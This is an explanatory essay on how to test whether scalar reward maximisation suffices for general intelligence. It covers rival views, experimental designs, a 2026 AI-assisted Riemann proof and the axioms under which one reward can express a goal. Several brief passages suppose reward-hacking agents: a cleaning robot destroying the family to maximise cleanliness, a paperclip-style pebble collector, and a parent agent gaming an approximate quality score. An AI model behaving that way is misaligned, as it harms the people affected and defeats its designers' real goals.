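# How to test whether scalar reward is enough for general intelligence before general AI exists

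## The claim that reward is enough, and the views that oppose it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that studies how a system can learn, by trial and error, to increase a numerical score called the reward. In 2021 four of its best-known researchers, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then at the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward might be enough to produce every ability people associate with intelligence. That would include general intelligence, which the paper defines as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts. Nobody has yet built a machine with general intelligence, so evidence for or against the proposal has to come from narrower systems and animal brains.

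### Learning from reward, and learning from data

An agent is whatever makes the decisions. The environment is everything else, including the agent's own body if it has one. At each time step t, the agent receives an observation O<sub>t</sub> and chooses an action A<sub>t</sub>, and the environment then produces the next observation. The agent also receives a reward R<sub>t</sub>, a single number (a scalar) that measures progress towards a goal. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from its history of observations and actions. Its objective is total reward over time, which may be a plain sum, an average per step, or a discounted sum R<sub>1</sub> + γR<sub>2</sub> + γ²R<sub>3</sub> + …, where γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

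Suppose a toy robot starts on square 3 of a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. It observes the number of its square and can step left or right. Reaching the charger on square 5 ends the run with a reward of 1. Reaching square 1 ends the run with a reward of 0, and every other step also yields 0. Nobody tells the robot where the charger is. If its first policy is to choose each step by flipping a fair coin, it reaches the charger in half its runs on average, so its expected total reward is 0.5.

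Over many runs the robot can record how often it reaches the charger from each square. Under the coin-flipping policy, it does so in a quarter of the runs that pass through square 2 and three quarters of those that pass through square 4. These fractions serve as forecasts of reward. The table of forecasts is a value function, and it gives the robot frequent guidance even though reward is rare. A step from square 3 to square 4 brings no reward, but it raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.75. The increase of 0.25 is a reward prediction error, which is the reward received plus the new forecast, minus the old forecast. The robot uses it to make stepping right from square 3 more likely. After enough runs it always steps right, and its expected total reward is 1. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview with Patel, Sutton explains chess in the same way. Capturing a piece raises the player's forecast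 of winning, and the rise immediately reinforces the move.

Large language models start with a different procedure, called pretraining. A neural network processes a large body of mostly human-made data, usually text, and at each position predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The text contains the right answer, and training adjusts the network to make that answer more probable. A learner that learns from reward finds out how well its own action went and has to discover for itself what would have gone better. In pretraining, the network gets a correct answer at every position, but its outputs don't affect what it receives next. For the robot in the corridor, pretraining would mean watching recordings of another robot and learning to predict its steps. It might learn the way to the charger very quickly, but it would also copy any detours and have no way to discover a second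 charger that the recorded robot never found.

Developers often combine learning from human examples with learning from reward. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, describe AlphaProof, a DeepMind theorem-proving system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but this does not show how far it would have got without the mathematicians' proofs, which is the kind of question the two sides dispute.

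### What the 2021 paper proposed

AI researchers traditionally gave each ability its own objective. They trained perception by scoring how well a program labelled objects, treated language as parsing or predicting words, and framed social intelligence as finding the equilibrium of a game. Silver and colleagues suggest that one objective could replace all of these, because pursuing even a simple goal in a complicated world requires many abilities.

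The main example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To keep hunger down, it must tell good nuts from bad, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places, and bluff so that other squirrels do not steal them. Perception, motor control, planning, memory and a little social intelligence all help to maximize a single reward. The paper counts this as an advantage over giving each ability its own objective, because a single reward explains why each ability exists and how it fits with the others.

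A second example uses a deliberately silly reward, +1 for each round pebble an agent collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent may need to classify pebbles, find its way to beaches and understand how tides move stones. Later it may need to persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent machinery, or build a pebble-collecting corporation. The example is meant to show that the choice of reward may hardly matter. The paper hypothesises that these abilities should appear even though nobody rewards them directly. This is a stronger claim than that a machine can learn to recognise objects if it is rewarded for each one it recognises, which the paper accepts is easy.

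The claim depends heavily on the word "maximise". An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would probably need to run a company to collect as many as possible. It could still do well without leaving the beach, and no reward signal guarantees that a real learner will ever leave. So there is a gap between the abilities that maximal reward would require and those a learning process will reach, and "Reward is enough" treats the two separately.

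### Three claims under one slogan

Discussions of "reward is enough" tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

Expression claim: one can write every goal as the maximisation of expected total scalar reward.

Demand claim: in a rich enough environment, behaviour that maximises reward must show the abilities of intelligence.

Learning claim: an agent that learns by trial and error to maximise reward will in practice acquire those abilities.

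The expression claim is older than the paper and is known as Sutton's "reward hypothesis". Silver and colleagues mention it in a footnote, mainly to distinguish it from their own hypothesis, and in the main text they say only that rewards can represent a wide variety of goals. Sutton goes further in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson. He says he believes the reward hypothesis, though it took him many years to become comfortable with it, and will keep the single number as his "null hypothesis" for as long as he can. On his account, a person who wants both a fancy car and a nice home has one goal and two strategies for reaching it, and people trade off such strategies all the time.

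"Reward is enough" makes the demand claim its official hypothesis and states it more firmly than its other claims, saying that in sufficiently complex environments, reward-maximising behaviour "must necessarily exhibit those abilities". Some of this firmness comes from how intelligence is defined. Sutton told Hanson that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition", and a claim that is true by definition predicts nothing. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat called the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that the paper repeated assertions instead of giving specific evidence. His complaint is fair for the squirrel example, which shows only that squirrel behaviour is consistent with maximising reward. McGill University's 2025 course slides, also titled *Reward is Enough*,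 present the paper as a thought experiment and suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better title. They add that most environments used in reinforcement-learning research are definitely not rich enough for the claim to apply, which is a significant problem for anyone hoping to test it in one.

The paper switches to the word "conjecture" for its learning claim, which is that powerful reinforcement-learning agents will in practice give rise to sophisticated intelligence when placed in complex environments. If so, it says, this is a complete pathway to general AI. Its evidence is a handful of narrow successes, including AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi from wins and losses alone. Sutton was more guarded a few months later, telling Hanson, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." In 2025 Silver and Sutton softened the wording again, writing that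 "there is an argument" that a single reward, optimised very effectively, may be sufficient. They also note that the environment may contain people and that the reward may come from human feedback. Sutton has not softened his position on human knowledge, however. According to 胡 (2026), in the Chinese news report *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, he told a conference in July 2026 that agents should develop from actions, observations and reward alone.

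*Reward is enough* also makes two concessions that any fair test has to respect. First, an environment may demand innate knowledge. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn what lions do. Evolution supplies such knowledge in animals and designers supply it in machines. The paper predicts that the innate share of an agent's knowledge will shrink as environments become richer and lives longer, but it gives no figure. Second, the paper offers no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency, meaning how much experience a learner needs to reach a given level. It says that the speed and extent of learning will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the learner's built-in biases, that one can construct environments in which learning fails, and that a good agent may require algorithms nobody has discovered. A sympathetic reader can therefore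 blame almost any single failure on the algorithm or on too little experience.

### The rival views

Some critics hold that a learner needs other teaching signals, above all prediction and imitation. In 2016 Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake in which learning to predict is the bulk, labelled examples are the icing, and reward is the cherry, because a reward carries so little information per trial. Patel argues to Sutton that copying people gives a model a reasonable starting point, so that it gets some answers right and reward has something to reinforce. He also cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and process a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Silver and colleagues had already argued that prediction by itself provides no principle for choosing actions,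 and that imitation may be limited to what people already do. But they let an agent learn to predict its observations if this helps it earn reward, and Sutton tells Patel that an agent's model of the world is "not learned from reward" but from "all the data." Sutton and his critics therefore largely agree about prediction. Their remaining disagreement is about human examples, which Sutton regards as a small addition to trial-and-error learning.

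Others accept learning from reward but deny that a single number is enough. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a reply to *Reward is enough*, argues for vector reward, in which an agent receives a separate number for each objective instead of one combined score. Animals, they point out, have to balance hunger, thirst, pain and social bonds, and pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. They hold that some preferences cannot be expressed as a single number, and that an agent which has seen only the combined score adapts badly when its priorities change. They disagree with *Reward is enough* less than their title suggests, since they accept that scalar reward suffices for knowledge, learning, imitation and basic language. They would also oppose scalar reward on safety grounds even if it did lead to general AI, because the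 pebble collector reminds them of the thought experiment about a machine that consumes the world to make paperclips. This safety objection concerns what people should build and does not affect whether the learning claim is true.

A third group holds that general competence requires built-in knowledge or structure. Earlier researchers wrote facts and rules by hand, as Doug Lenat did in the Cyc project. Sutton recalls in the AIhub conversation that Marvin Minsky's estimate of how many facts a machine would need grew from ten thousand to a hundred thousand to a million. Newer work builds in less. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) presents a program with no neural network that searches for short rules, guided by hand-made pattern-matchers for what it calls core knowledge. The program solves only 13.33% of the public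 evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, but its price of $0.000035 per task suggests that a little structure can replace a great deal of training. Case and Danger want to combine such structure with neural networks rather than return to purely symbolic AI. Sutton argues against relying on built-in knowledge in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which says that methods that scale with computation have in the end beaten methods that rely on what researchers know. But even he says, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle.

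Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two computer scientists, object to the fixed objective, which the other critics do not challenge. In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal seldom resemble the goal. Engineers developed vacuum tubes without computers in mind, and someone who rewarded only progress towards a computer would have had no reason to fund them. On their view, an agent that seeks steady progress towards a distant goal will tend to get stuck, and more experience will not free it. Stanley and Lehman recommend open-ended search, which keeps producing new and learnable things without a fixed final objective. A defender of reward can answer that novelty can also be scored, and Sutton does think that an agent's reward should include a component for understanding its environment better. It is not obvious whether such an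 agent still counts as maximising a reward in the sense of the 2021 paper.

### Why forecasters need an answer

The dispute bears on which research programmes can reach general AI, and on whether the supply of human data limits them. Silver and Sutton argue that it limits the current approach. They wrote in 2025 that developers had used up most of the high-quality human data in mathematics, coding and science, or soon would. They also argued that a system that learns only to satisfy human judges cannot discover strategies those judges undervalue. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton calls using artificial data to get around this limit "a big mistake". His colleague Khurram Javed adds that people still have to decide which artificial data are good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck.

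If the learning claim holds without human examples, a forecaster should pay less attention to the stock of text and more to computing power and the supply of rich environments. Investors are already backing this possibility. Silver's company Ineffable Intelligence has committed itself to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning (Kahn, 2026), and Sutton and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. If human examples are indispensable, these look like poor investments, and companies that pretrain on human data first have the better starting point. The vector view would change the forecast less, since a developer can add more reward signals and keep the rest of the method. Stanley and Lehman's view would change it most, because it implies that a programme aimed directly at general intelligence could improve on its chosen measure for years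 and still fail to reach its goal.

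## Stating the claim so that a result could count against it

### Why the demand claim is hard to refute

Whether one number can express every goal is mostly a mathematical question, but the demand claim and the learning claim can be tested by experiment. The demand claim is hard to test because the words "rich enough" and "maximises" can be interpreted to fit almost any result. If an environment is said to require an ability when every policy without it earns less than the best possible reward, then any policy that earns the best possible reward has that ability by definition. If an agent lacks the ability, either it was not maximising reward or the environment did not require the ability.

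Herbert Roitblat's main objection in TechTalks is that this reasoning is circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as a flexible ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence as the maximisation of reward. Roitblat compares them to the character in Molière who explains that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The best reply is that the 2021 paper also names perception, language, social intelligence and imitation, which psychologists can test without mentioning reward, and predicts that a reward for something else will produce them. That prediction could be false in any particular environment.

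The toy robot in its corridor shows how to check. In the original corridor it needs no memory, because stepping right from every square earns the full reward of 1. Suppose instead that the charger is equally likely to be at either end. A lamp shows which end before the robot can move, then goes dark. Reaching the wrong end stops the run with a reward of 0. A robot that remembers the lamp earns 1 every time. A robot that sees only the number of its current square behaves the same way whatever the lamp showed, so it earns at most 0.5 on average. The difference of 0.5 measures how much the new corridor requires memory.

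Nobody can do this calculation for a squirrel or a pebble collector, and intuition is a poor substitute. Silver and colleagues argue that a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need social intelligence, for example to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. Such a robot would still need perception and planning, so the example does not refute the demand claim, but it shows that a list of required abilities is guesswork until someone knows the best policy.

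### Fixing the environment, the budget and the inputs

Silver and colleagues' learning claim is that an agent that can keep adjusting its behaviour to improve its reward must "ultimately" acquire any ability its environment repeatedly requires. No finite experiment can contradict this, because the claim has no time limit. A testable version would be that a named learner, with listed inputs and a stated amount of experience in a named environment, will reach a set score on a set test in, say, eight of ten runs.

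A longer corridor shows why the budget matters. Suppose the corridor has n squares, the charger is on square n, and the robot starts on square 2. If the robot flips a coin for each step, it reaches the charger before falling back to square 1 with probability 1/(n − 1). With 1,001 squares, that is one run in a thousand on average. Every reward is zero until the first success, so a robot whose forecasts start at zero has nothing to learn from before then. The chance of seeing no reward is about 90% in 100 runs and under 1% in 5,000. Failure is therefore expected after 100 runs, but after 5,000 it is evidence against the robot's learning method. Neither result counts against the demand claim, because walking right is still the best policy.

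If a learner fails in a corridor designed to give it little or no reward, that is weak evidence against the conjecture of Silver and colleagues, who allow for such artificial cases. A fairer test uses an environment that the conjecture's supporters have accepted in advance.

### Ways of explaining away a result

After a failure, a defender can say that the agent was not powerful enough. The 2021 paper makes this easy because it defines a good agent simply as one that performs well at maximising reward. Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, complains that without a measure of power he cannot tell what "sufficiently powerful" means. The experimenter should therefore first require the agent to reach set scores in other environments, then train it at several budgets, each ten times the last. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test is unresolved. If the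 score has stayed flat over the last tenfold increase, the failure counts against that learner, and similar failures by quite different algorithms begin to count against the learning claim.

A defender can also say that the environment was not rich enough. To rule out this objection, the experimenter should show before training that the ability raises the score, as memory does in the corridor with the lamp. The experimenter can do this by having a person or a hand-built program play with and without the ability and comparing the scores. Anyone who would have cited a success in that environment as support for the claim then has to accept a failure there as evidence against it.

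Glukhov worries that defenders of the claim can also enlarge the reward until it fits any behaviour. He argues that most of the gains from innovation go to the rest of society, so a typical innovator can expect little reward or even a loss. A defender can add a sense of calling to the innovator's reward, but then nobody can say what the innovator is maximising. Glukhov prefers the approach of John Stuart Mill, who limited his theory of wealth-seeking people to behaviour that the pursuit of wealth causes. Glukhov's objection is serious when researchers have to infer the reward from behaviour, as they do with people and animals. Alexander raises a similar problem with treating evolution as reward learning, because it is unclear whether an organism with twenty weak children is fitter than one with three strong ones. The objection is much weaker for a machine, whose reward is a piece of code.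 The experimenter should publish that code before training and treat any later change as a new experiment.

Critics can also protect their view from counterevidence by crediting every success to something the designers supplied. Roitblat points out that DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of the game, a representation of the board, a method of searching through possible moves, and copies of itself to play against. He says that for reward to be enough, it would have to work without such constraints. But every learner needs some actions to choose from and some procedure for learning, so no success could count by this standard. Critics should instead say in advance which input they expect success to depend on, so that an experimenter can remove it and measure how much performance drops.

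### The strict and broad versions

The remaining way to explain away a contrary result is to say that an extra teaching signal was only another observation. Silver and colleagues allow this when they answer the worry that reward carries too little information. They say that an effective agent may use "additional experiential signals", such as forecasts of future reward, learned predictions of observations, and the sight of other agents at work.

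These signals have different sources. The toy robot's forecasts come entirely from reward, since it rates square 4 highly only because runs through square 4 have tended to end at the charger. But the robot can learn a model of the world even on runs that bring no reward, for example by predicting that a step right from square 3 leads to square 4 and correcting itself whenever it is wrong.

Under the strict version of the learning claim, every update to the learner must come from reward alone, so the learner can use the forecasts but not the world model. Under the broad version, the learner can also build its own training signals from what it observes, but it gets no human examples, labels or hand-set objectives. The strict version also rules out everything the broad version does. Sutton's position is close to the broad version, since he thinks an agent should learn its model of the world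 from all its data. An experiment in which a learner fails on reward alone but succeeds with a world model would therefore refute the strict version but not Sutton's position.

Other agents in the environment make it harder to decide what counts as human data. A program that plays against copies of itself gets no human data from watching its opponent. But Silver and colleagues also mention teachers and libraries as things a human brain may encounter in its environment. If an artificial agent may have these too, it could read the whole internet and still count as learning from reward, and few of the critics would object to a claim that weak. For a test to be meaningful, human-made material has to count as human data whether it is supplied as a training set or observed in the environment.

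### The input list

An input list records everything an experiment gives the learner besides reward. The experimenter should write it before training and note for each entry who made it, how much of it there is, and whether it changes the learner's parameters. If another model produced an entry, the list should also include that model's inputs. For example, synthetic text from a model that learned from human text is still indirectly human data.

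| Input | What to record | Strict version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final goal | The code, and who wrote it | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rewards for intermediate steps | Each one, and why someone added it | Breach | Breach |
| People's ratings of behaviour | Number of raters and ratings | Breach | Breach |
| Human text, recordings or demonstrations | Amount, source and route to the learner | Breach | Breach |
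| Forecasts of future reward | How the learner updates them | Allowed | Allowed |
| Predictions of the learner's own observations | What it predicts, and which parts they train | Breach | Allowed |
| Bonus for novelty | The formula, and whether it was tuned to the task | Breach | Allowed if general |
| Simulator rules that only run the world | The rules, and any human content in the world | Allowed | Allowed |
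| Simulator rules the learner plans with | Whether the plans also train it | Breach if they do | Allowed |
| Architecture and available actions | Parts fitted to the task, and behaviour before training | Allowed | Allowed |
| Curriculum | Who or what chose the order of tasks | Allowed only if automatic and based on reward | Allowed only if automatic |
| Choice of settings | Number of settings tried, and on which tasks | Allowed | Allowed |

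Some of these rulings are debatable. Silver and colleagues, for instance, accept human feedback as a source of reward, but a rating is a label, and a learner that depends on raters cannot show what it would learn without them. A human-ordered curriculum violates both versions because each stage is in effect an objective set by hand. An architecture violates neither, since every learner has one, but if a component already has the ability under test, the result cannot show whether reward can produce that ability. Similarly, experimenters should choose settings on separate tasks, or their own trial and error will affect the result.

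Recording behaviour before training guards against a mistake that Roitblat finds in B. F. Skinner's experiments. Skinner rewarded pigeons for pecking a lit key, but it later emerged that pigeons in a dark box peck a lit key without any reward. The set-up therefore made learning from reward look easier than it was.

Under these rulings, AlphaZero supports only the broad version. It plans using the exact rules of the game, and its neural network learns partly by copying the moves its search selects, so reward is not the only source of its updates. AlphaProof supports neither version, because it started from mathematicians' proofs.

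### What each view predicts

The table below lists the results that supporters of each view should expect. Most entries are inferences from the arguments on each side, and supporters may want to amend them before a test begins.

| View | Ceiling | Sample efficiency | Transfer to new goals | Adding or removing a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict version | A reward-only learner eventually matches any other | No promise | Good after training in a varied world | Removing other signals slows learning but does not lower the ceiling |
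| Broad version | A learner without human data matches or passes one with it | Slow at first, better once it has a world model | Good, because the world model still applies | Removing the world model may lower the ceiling, but removing human data does not |
| Other teaching signals are needed | A learner without human examples or prediction levels off early | Very poor without them | Depends on the breadth of the data | Adding them raises the ceiling as well as the speed |
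| Vector reward is needed | A single score does well while priorities stay fixed | Similar while priorities stay fixed | Poor for a single-score learner when priorities change | Splitting the score into its parts speeds up adaptation |
| Built-in structure is needed | A general learner levels off on unfamiliar problems | Structure greatly reduces the experience needed | A structured learner needs only a few examples | More experience cannot make up for removing the structure |
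| Open-ended search is needed | A learner with a fixed, ambitious goal gets stuck | More experience does not free it | A varied stock of skills helps with new goals | Dropping the fixed goal improves the final result |

Learning speed alone is a poor way to distinguish these views. Suppose learner A starts from human examples and reaches a score of 60 after a million steps, while learner B has no human examples and needs fifty million. That result is consistent with every view in the table, because even the 2021 paper doesn't guarantee sample efficiency. Now suppose A levels off at 80. If B later passes 80, the broad version gains support. If B stays at 65 as its training increases from a hundred million steps to a billion, the case for human examples becomes much stronger. The comparison should report computing power as well as steps, because A's human examples contain experience that B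 has to gather for itself.

Glukhov makes one prediction specific enough to test directly. He argues that no agent trained on a single reward could arrive at block codes, a way of protecting messages from noise that he regards as a human invention. The simplest protection is to send every bit N times. The chance of an error falls roughly as f<sup>N</sup>, where f is less than 1, while the number of bits sent grows in proportion to N. The reward therefore has the form R(N) = −αf<sup>N</sup> − βN, where α and β set the importance of errors and of message length. It peaks at some number of repeats, which Glukhov argues optimisation can find. A block code is far more efficient, because it sends the data once with a few extra bits that let the receiver correct errors. One of the earliest, Hamming's code, protects four bits against any single error by adding three, whereas sending every bit three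 times adds eight.

Glukhov's argument works if N is the only thing the learner can vary. If the learner can choose every bit it sends, it can also use block codes, and the same reward can favour them. An experimenter could give a learner a noisy channel, reward it for each message that arrives intact, deduct some reward for each bit it sends, and keep all human writing about codes away from it. Glukhov would be wrong if the learner produced a block code, but he would have a real case if qualified learners kept settling on repetition as their resources grew.

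### Alexander's test

Alexander proposes a harder skill, designing reinforcement-learning agents. People can design good ones, so a general intelligence should be able to as well. If reward cannot train an agent to do this, reward is not enough for at least one human ability.

In each round, Alexander's test environment picks a random number k and gives the agent exactly k keystrokes to write a program for a new "child" agent, with a mathematical proof that the program is an agent. It then scores the child with a quality measure f and gives the parent that score as reward. An invalid entry earns −1. The fixed number of keystrokes stops the parent from repeatedly writing trivial children. Without it, a parent that could write a child that scores 1 in ten keystrokes would never use a hundred to write one that scores 2. He also rules out rewarding the parent for typing a particular program word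 for word, because that would require no ingenuity.

Much depends on f. The best-known candidate for f, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, can only be approximated. If the approximation is poor, the parent might learn to get high scores without designing good agents.

Silver and colleagues could also answer that Alexander's environment rewards agent design directly, while their hypothesis concerns abilities that appear without direct reward. Alexander anticipates this and argues that in any less direct environment, a clever agent might earn the reward without designing anything. But success in his test would show only that reward can teach a skill it directly targets, which the 2021 paper treats as the easy case. Failure by agents that had qualified elsewhere would be much more damaging to the hypothesis, because it would mean that reward could not teach the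 skill even when the skill was rewarded directly. The input list matters here too, since a language model trained on thousands of human-written agents would violate both versions, however good the agents it designed were.

### The Riemann proof as a result that separates nothing

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In Rubinstein's own check, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*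 (2026), all 175,187 files compiled and a second, independently written checker found no errors.

Few people expected the proof so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that a panel of expert forecasters had given only a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The proof should change anyone's view of how fast AI is advancing, but it provides little evidence about whether reward is enough.

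Claude does not meet the input conditions of either version of the learning claim, because its training used both human data and reward. Anthropic trained a recent Claude model, offered in two configurations called Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on publicly available information from the internet, other datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It also pays workers to choose between its models' answers. For another model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) lists prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning.

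Each side can easily explain the proof. A defender of reward can point to Claude's reinforcement learning and to the fact that no human text contained the proof. Someone who thinks human examples are indispensable can point to the published theorems the proof relies on, which Rubinstein has begun to catalogue. Someone who favours built-in structure can point to Lean, whose rules and library people wrote. Alpöge's part in the work is another human input. If a result is about equally likely under every view, it barely changes the odds between them.

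To separate the views, an experimenter would have to train three systems with equal computing power and test them on the same unsolved problems. The first would get only pretraining, the second would get pretraining followed by reward, and the third would get only Lean's basic rules and a reward for each valid proof of a given statement. If the third matched the second, the case for human examples in mathematics would be much weaker. The result would still be about mathematics, because, as Williams notes, the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

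## Checking whether one number can express the goal

Scalar reward cannot express every goal a person could have, because some ordinary-looking preferences match no scalar reward. But many of the standard counterexamples no longer hold if the reward can depend on earlier events as well as the present step.

### Five conditions on preferences

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries. A lottery assigns probabilities to possible histories, and a history h is a sequence of observations and actions. A ≽ B means that lottery A is at least as good as lottery B, and A ~ B means that they are equally good. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B yields A with probability p and B otherwise. A transition t is one observation and one action, and t·A is lottery A with t added to the start of each history. The paper proves that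 a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each transition can express the preferences if and only if five conditions hold.

| Condition | In symbols | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | Refusing to rank justice against mercy |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea |
| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for p between 0 and 1 | Keeping average energy use below a limit |
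| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p | Treating one outcome as infinitely bad |
| Temporal γ-indifference | (t·A + γB)/(1 + γ) ~ (t·B + γA)/(1 + γ), where γ depends only on t | Wanting a different action from last time |

Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1940s theory of rational choice. Together they guarantee that each history h has a utility u(h), and that the better of two lotteries has the higher expected utility. Bowling and colleagues add temporal γ-indifference, which requires that putting the same step t in front of two futures A and B multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ(t), so that u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)). The added step can therefore shrink the difference but cannot reverse it. Utility then has the form u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is the usual discounted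 sum of rewards except that the discount can vary from step to step.

A goal that limits an average can break independence. Suppose a delivery robot must deliver as many parcels as it can while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. Its short route delivers 5 parcels for 10 units, and its long route delivers 8 parcels for 14. The short route is better because the long one exceeds the limit. If a coin flip decides each morning whether the robot goes out, the short route averages 2.5 parcels for 5 units, and the long route averages 4 parcels for 7. Both are now within the limit, so the long route is better. Mixing each route with the same chance of a day at home has reversed the preference, so no scalar reward can express this goal, even one that depends on the robot's entire history.

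Bowling and colleagues conclude that constraints of this kind fall outside the conditions under which the hypothesis holds. An average energy budget is an ordinary thing to want, so it is hard to defend the claim that a scalar reward can express every goal, even though a defender can argue that independence is part of having a rational goal.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies a preference that violates continuity. One outcome is so bad that any safe option beats any gamble that might lead to it. A gamble between a good outcome and this disaster is therefore worse than a safe but mediocre outcome if the disaster has any chance of happening, and better if it has none. No probability makes the two equal, so no scalar reward can express the preference. Two numbers can, if the agent first compares the chances of avoiding disaster and uses ordinary reward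 only to break ties. This ordering is lexicographic, like alphabetical order.

A single reward with a large penalty for disaster can often reproduce a preference for avoiding disaster first and comparing other reward second. Suppose any two policies either have the same probability of disaster or differ in it by at least 0.001, and their other reward differs by at most 100. A penalty of more than 100,000 then ranks the policies in the same order. But the designer has to know these figures in advance, and if the probabilities could differ by as little as one in a billion, the penalty would have to be a million times larger.

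### A task that needs memory

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) covers only rewards that depend on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state. Precup and Singh co-wrote both this paper and "Reward is enough". The paper treats a task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies earn the maximum and every other policy earns less.

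The paper's smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. For instance, a robot might pass through room 1 and then room 2, pressing a red or a blue button in each. Let R<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>1</sub> be the rewards for red and blue in room 1, and R<sub>2</sub> and B<sub>2</sub> the rewards in room 2. The acceptable policies earn R<sub>1</sub> + B<sub>2</sub> and B<sub>1</sub> + R<sub>2</sub>. The unacceptable ones earn R<sub>1</sub> + R<sub>2</sub> and B<sub>1</sub> + B<sub>2</sub>. The two acceptable policies' rewards add up to the same total as the two unacceptable policies' rewards, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

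A designer who only wants the job done can reward red in room 1 and blue in room 2. The robot will then do something acceptable, but blue followed by red, which is also acceptable, would earn nothing. The designer can fix this by adding memory, so that the robot's state in room 2 includes the button it pressed in room 1, and giving a reward of 1 for pressing the other button.

Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to temporal γ-indifference, because the best action in room 2 depends on what came before. They dismiss another of the 2021 examples, in which the task distinguishes between two policies that differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches. Those policies produce identical histories, so it is hard to see why anyone should prefer one.

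Tasks that no reward can express turn up even among randomly chosen ones. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks for each of many small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every environment, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm finds a reward that works or shows that none exists, in polynomial time. An experimenter working in a small environment should run it before training, to avoid blaming the learner for failing a task its reward could not express.

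### Three policies and the smaller total

Suppose a robot collects food and water and has three policies. In each episode, the food policy yields 10 units of food and no water, the water policy yields 10 units of water and no food, and the balanced policy yields 4 units of each. If food has weight w and water has weight 1 − w, the food policy scores 10w, the water policy 10(1 − w), and the balanced policy 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the food policy or the water policy always scores at least 5, and no weighted sum picks the balanced policy. But if the robot scores each episode by the amount of whichever resource it has less of, the policies score 0, 0 and 4, and it prefers the balanced one.

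A defender of scalar reward can reply by replacing the weighted sum with a single reward, given only at the end of the episode and equal to the smaller total. The robot then has to remember both running totals, unless it can read them from a gauge. It should look for water when it has 6 units of food and 2 of water, and for food when those amounts are reversed. A robot that knows only its location cannot tell these situations apart or forecast its final reward.

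The designer can also give the same reward gradually, by rewarding each increase in the smaller total. This is a special case of a construction by Bowling and colleagues, in which the reward for transition t after history h is u(h·t) − u(h). The construction works for any preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. In general it requires remembering the whole history, which may be more than a real agent can store, but the food and water robot needs to remember only two numbers.

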